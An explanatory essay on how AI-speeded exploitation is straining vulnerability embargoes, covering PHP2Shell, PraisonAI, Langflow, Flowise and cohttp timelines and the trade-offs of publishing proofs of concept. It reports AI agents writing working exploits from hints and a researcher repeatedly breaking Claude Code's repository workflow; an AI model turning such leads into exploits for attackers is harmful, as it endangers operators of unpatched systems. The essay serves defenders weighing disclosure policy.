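In October 2026 an embargo broke on PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the web programming language PHP. According to the finders' timeline, reproduced in Willison (2026), they reported the flaws on 24 August, the PHP developers acknowledged the report four weeks later, and the fix was due on 21 October. On 20 October someone leaked information on a public forum. But an Amazon honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, had already logged an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

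The forum post can't have prompted an attempt made three days earlier. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws, which may have leaked earlier or been discovered independently.

Two people can independently find the same flaw in quick succession. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first. If outsiders have a 1% chance each day of finding a given flaw, the chance that someone finds it during an embargo of n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 7% for a week, 26% for 30 days and 60% for 90 days. A long embargo therefore gives attackers more chances to find the flaw, although the second finder may be honest, as in the Linux case.

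### PraisonAI: a probe in under four hours

Publication starts a race between attackers and users. PraisonAI, the agent framework with 120 advisories in Costa's count, included an old server program with its login check switched off. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents or start the workflow that its owner had set up. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, gives a timeline from the sensors of the security company Sysdig:

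| Time on 11 May 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:56 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
| 17:32 | A scanner contacts a sensor and looks for commonly exposed files and pages |
| 17:40 | The scanner requests PraisonAI's version file and, two seconds later, the list of agents |
| 17:41 | It requests the list of agents again |

The first targeted request came 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory. It was a probe to check whether the server was vulnerable. A server with the flaw sends the list without asking for a login, which confirms that the bypass works. The scanner never sent the second kind of request, which starts the workflow. Clark reports no successful attacks, such as someone running the owner's tools or spending the owner's credit with a model provider.

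Even the link to the advisory is an inference, though a reasonable one. The scanner used the name "CVE-Detector/1.0" and requested a file specific to PraisonAI, but it also tried dozens of other addresses used by agents and MCP servers. Clark gives no data on earlier traffic for comparison.

The Hacker News quotes the maintainers' advisory and gives 4.6.34 as the fixed version. Clark says the newest version on PyPI was 4.6.33 "at the time of publication". If he means the advisory's publication, users who read it immediately could not install a fixed version from PyPI.

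### Langflow and Flowise

Attackers went further with Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first exploitation attempt about 20 hours after the advisory of 17 March. Sysdig had set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as honeypots within hours of the advisory. The first attackers ran a command on these that shows which account the program uses. About 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker began copying environment variables, where Langflow installations often keep their API keys.

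The attackers' code therefore ran, but on honeypots. The attempts came from six IP addresses, and Sysdig's analysis suggests that as few as two operators may have been behind them. Evidence from outside the honeypots came a week later. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and gave federal civilian agencies until 8 April, three weeks after the first attempts, to apply the fix.

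Sysdig found no public proof of concept when the attempts began. The advisory named the vulnerable entry point and explained how an attacker could get code into it, which was enough for someone to write an exploit.

Flowise, another visual agent builder, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek dates the patch to September 2025. longform.social reports that the security company VulnCheck first detected exploitation on 6 April 2026, more than six months later. There may have been earlier attacks that VulnCheck's sensors didn't detect.

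Users who updated during those six months were safe from this flaw, and a longer embargo would have done little to protect the rest. Between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers were open to the internet in April, though nobody had established how many still ran a vulnerable version. tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms* notes that Flowise's maintainers archived the project in mid-August, so flaws found now may never be fixed.

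### Madhavapeddy's argument about clues

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks that attackers no longer need to wait for an advisory. In August 2026 he helped fix a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a library for web servers written in the programming language OCaml. OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) records the dates:

- 11 August: the finder reports the flaw privately.
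- 14 August: the proposed fix becomes public.
- 20 August: the fixed version comes out.

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that his website began to receive requests that matched the flaw about ten minutes after he made the proposed fix public. He concludes that automated programs watch public repositories for security fixes.

He also tested how much information an AI agent needs. Before studying the patch closely, he told an agent to look for path-handling problems in the affected code. One model refused, but another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related flaws and wrote an exploit that worked on a local server in under a minute. A mailing-list question or an odd code change could give an attacker's agent the same hint. If so, keeping the details secret gains very little time once the general subject is known.

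The test is better evidence than the website's logs. Scanners have sent path traversal requests to web servers for decades, and Madhavapeddy doesn't report how many his site normally receives. If such requests arrived at random, averaging one an hour, the chance of at least one in any given ten-minute period would be about 15%. A count from the previous week would show whether the timing was unusual.

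The test has limits too, because Madhavapeddy knew which code to examine and path traversal is one of the easier flaws to exploit. Attackers had more trouble with PHP2Shell. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) found that most public demonstrations didn't work reliably, because an attack has to get past a defence that randomises where a program's data sits in memory. But harder flaws are becoming cheaper to exploit. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic reported that a model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Many flaws in agent frameworks are closer to the cohttp case, since exploiting a missing login or an unchecked file path doesn't require manipulating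 memory.

Madhavapeddy supports his case with two published figures. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and one (7%) without them. This shows the value of a full description, which gives more detail than a rumour.

The other figure is a mean time to exploit of −7 days. Madhavapeddy takes this to mean that exploitation now comes before the patch, but a few early attacks can make a mean negative. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days. Attackers who exploit a flaw before it is patched also can't have learned about it from the patch. Their attacks are evidence of leaks and independent discovery, which are a different reason to doubt long embargoes.

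#### Fixes that give the flaw away

Linux developers have traditionally fixed many flaws in public without mentioning security, hoping that nobody would notice one change among thousands. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes how this approach failed in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim shared a patch openly and explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. Somebody else recognised what the patch was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

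The essay also reports a quick test with three AI models. All three recognised a security fix from the full record of the change. Given only the altered lines, one model rated a security fix as certain, one as probable and one as improbable. The test ran each model once and included no ordinary changes for comparison, so it can't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through.

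A fix can also help people find the next flaw. Elad Meged, who repeatedly broke Claude Code's default repository workflow, told Help Net Security that each patch showed where Anthropic had moved the boundary, and so where to look next.

### Ways to respond

Madhavapeddy objects to each of three options, according to tl;dr sec's summary. One is to prepare fixes in a private copy of the project, which hides the change but rules out GitHub's automated tests. He made the cohttp fix public because he wanted more people to check it, and it was visible for six days before users had a release to install. Publishing the code, the release and the advisory together would have removed most of that gap. For a serious flaw, inviting a few reviewers to a private copy and running the tests separately may be worth the extra work.

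Another option is to ship fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome. Google can update Chrome directly because it is a single program that Google controls. A library's developer has to wait for every product that contains the library to adopt the fix. A desktop agent could update itself like Chrome, but a framework built into another company's service could not.

Large network providers can also block requests that look like an attack before website owners have updated. Small open-source projects have no such network. Providers disagree about when to deploy these blocking rules. Hackaday summarises the advice in Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* as "protect first, publish second", meaning that providers should deploy the rules, warn customers privately and leave the blog post until after the advisory. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* objects to visible rules before the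 agreed date, because attackers can send test requests, see which ones the network blocks and work out the flaw. Both companies sell this kind of protection. Fastly's objection is much weaker once the advisory is public. Blocking rules also can't protect a tool on a user's own computer, because the harmful file name never crosses the provider's network.

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* favours very short embargoes, on the grounds that AI speeds up defenders as well as attackers. But people are still slower than the tools. The PHP developers took four weeks to acknowledge their report, and Madhavapeddy points out that writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an exploit. With a deadline of a few days, a small team might have to choose between a rushed fix and no fix.

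Some maintainers would drop embargoes. In Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list thread, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is trivial for others to find. Alan Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers seemed to agree. But in Duarte and colleagues' tests, the same model found far more flaws with a better procedure, so a flaw that one team finds isn't always easy for another to find.

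Bressers argues instead from the burden on volunteers. He welcomes curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and reminds developers that open-source licences include no promise of fixes. He accepts that leaving a critical flaw in public view for months may help attackers, but thinks people should first ask whether a policy helps the developers. He describes his predictions as speculation. Curl's compromise, which keeps high-severity and critical flaws private, would suit many agent frameworks because it saves effort on minor reports and keeps an embargo for flaws that let a stranger run commands with a single request.

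Waiting for a CVE identifier can also delay a release. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that GitHub used to assign identifiers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood releases the fixes anyway and marks the identifier as pending. This makes the fix harder to match with an advisory, but leaving users without the fix for a month would be worse.

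### How much detail to publish

Once a fix is available, the publisher still has to decide how much to explain.

| What the publisher releases | Who gains most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory only: versions, harm and remedy | Users who just need to update | Other developers learn little from the mistake |
| Technical account without a PoC | Developers with similar code, and readers judging the finding | Attackers no longer have to search for the flaw |
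| Full PoC alongside the fix | Users testing their own installations, and makers of scanners | Attackers who couldn't have written one can use it |
| Full PoC after a delay | The same defenders, but later | Defenders lack the test while most systems are still exposed |

These levels overlap in practice. For the hypothetical note-reading server, a short advisory might state only that callers can read files outside the workspace in versions 1.2.0 to 1.4.1, but a competent attacker could work out the remaining details from the public fix. Langflow's advisory had no PoC but explained the mechanism, and the official cohttp record includes an example of a request that escapes the permitted folder.

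Withholding a PoC does less to stop skilled attackers than those who depend on ready-made tools, although AI agents are making the second group smaller. The delay also has to give organisations enough time to patch. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, so if a PoC came out on day 20, about half of organisations would still be exposed.

An administrator can run a PoC before and after an update to check that the fix works, and outsiders can use it to check the researcher's claim. But the PoC has to be reliable, because if an administrator tries one of the faulty PHP2Shell demonstrations and nothing happens, the server may still be vulnerable.

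Publishing a PoC before any fix exists is much harder to defend. Akamai describes how one company confirmed the PHP2Shell leak but withheld technical details, while an independent researcher released a PoC before the patch. Users had no update to install yet, so the PoC mostly helped attackers. A warning with temporary protective steps would have served users better. For most agent frameworks, the best default is an advisory on the day of the fix, with enough detail for users to judge their exposure, and a full PoC some weeks later.

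Researchers can also publish their method but withhold the names of affected products to avoid helping attackers, as the email-agent study did. VIPER-MCP withheld CVE identifiers too. Readers can still assess the method, but users can't tell whether they run an affected product, and outsiders can't check the count of flaws. Withholding these details is reasonable while the flaws remain unfixed, as they did in the email-agent study. Once a maintainer has released a fix, users need to know the product's name.

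According to Fixed Intel, VulnCheck gave its Flowise exploit samples and detection rules only to customers. This keeps the samples away from casual attackers, but it also excludes the small teams least able to pay.
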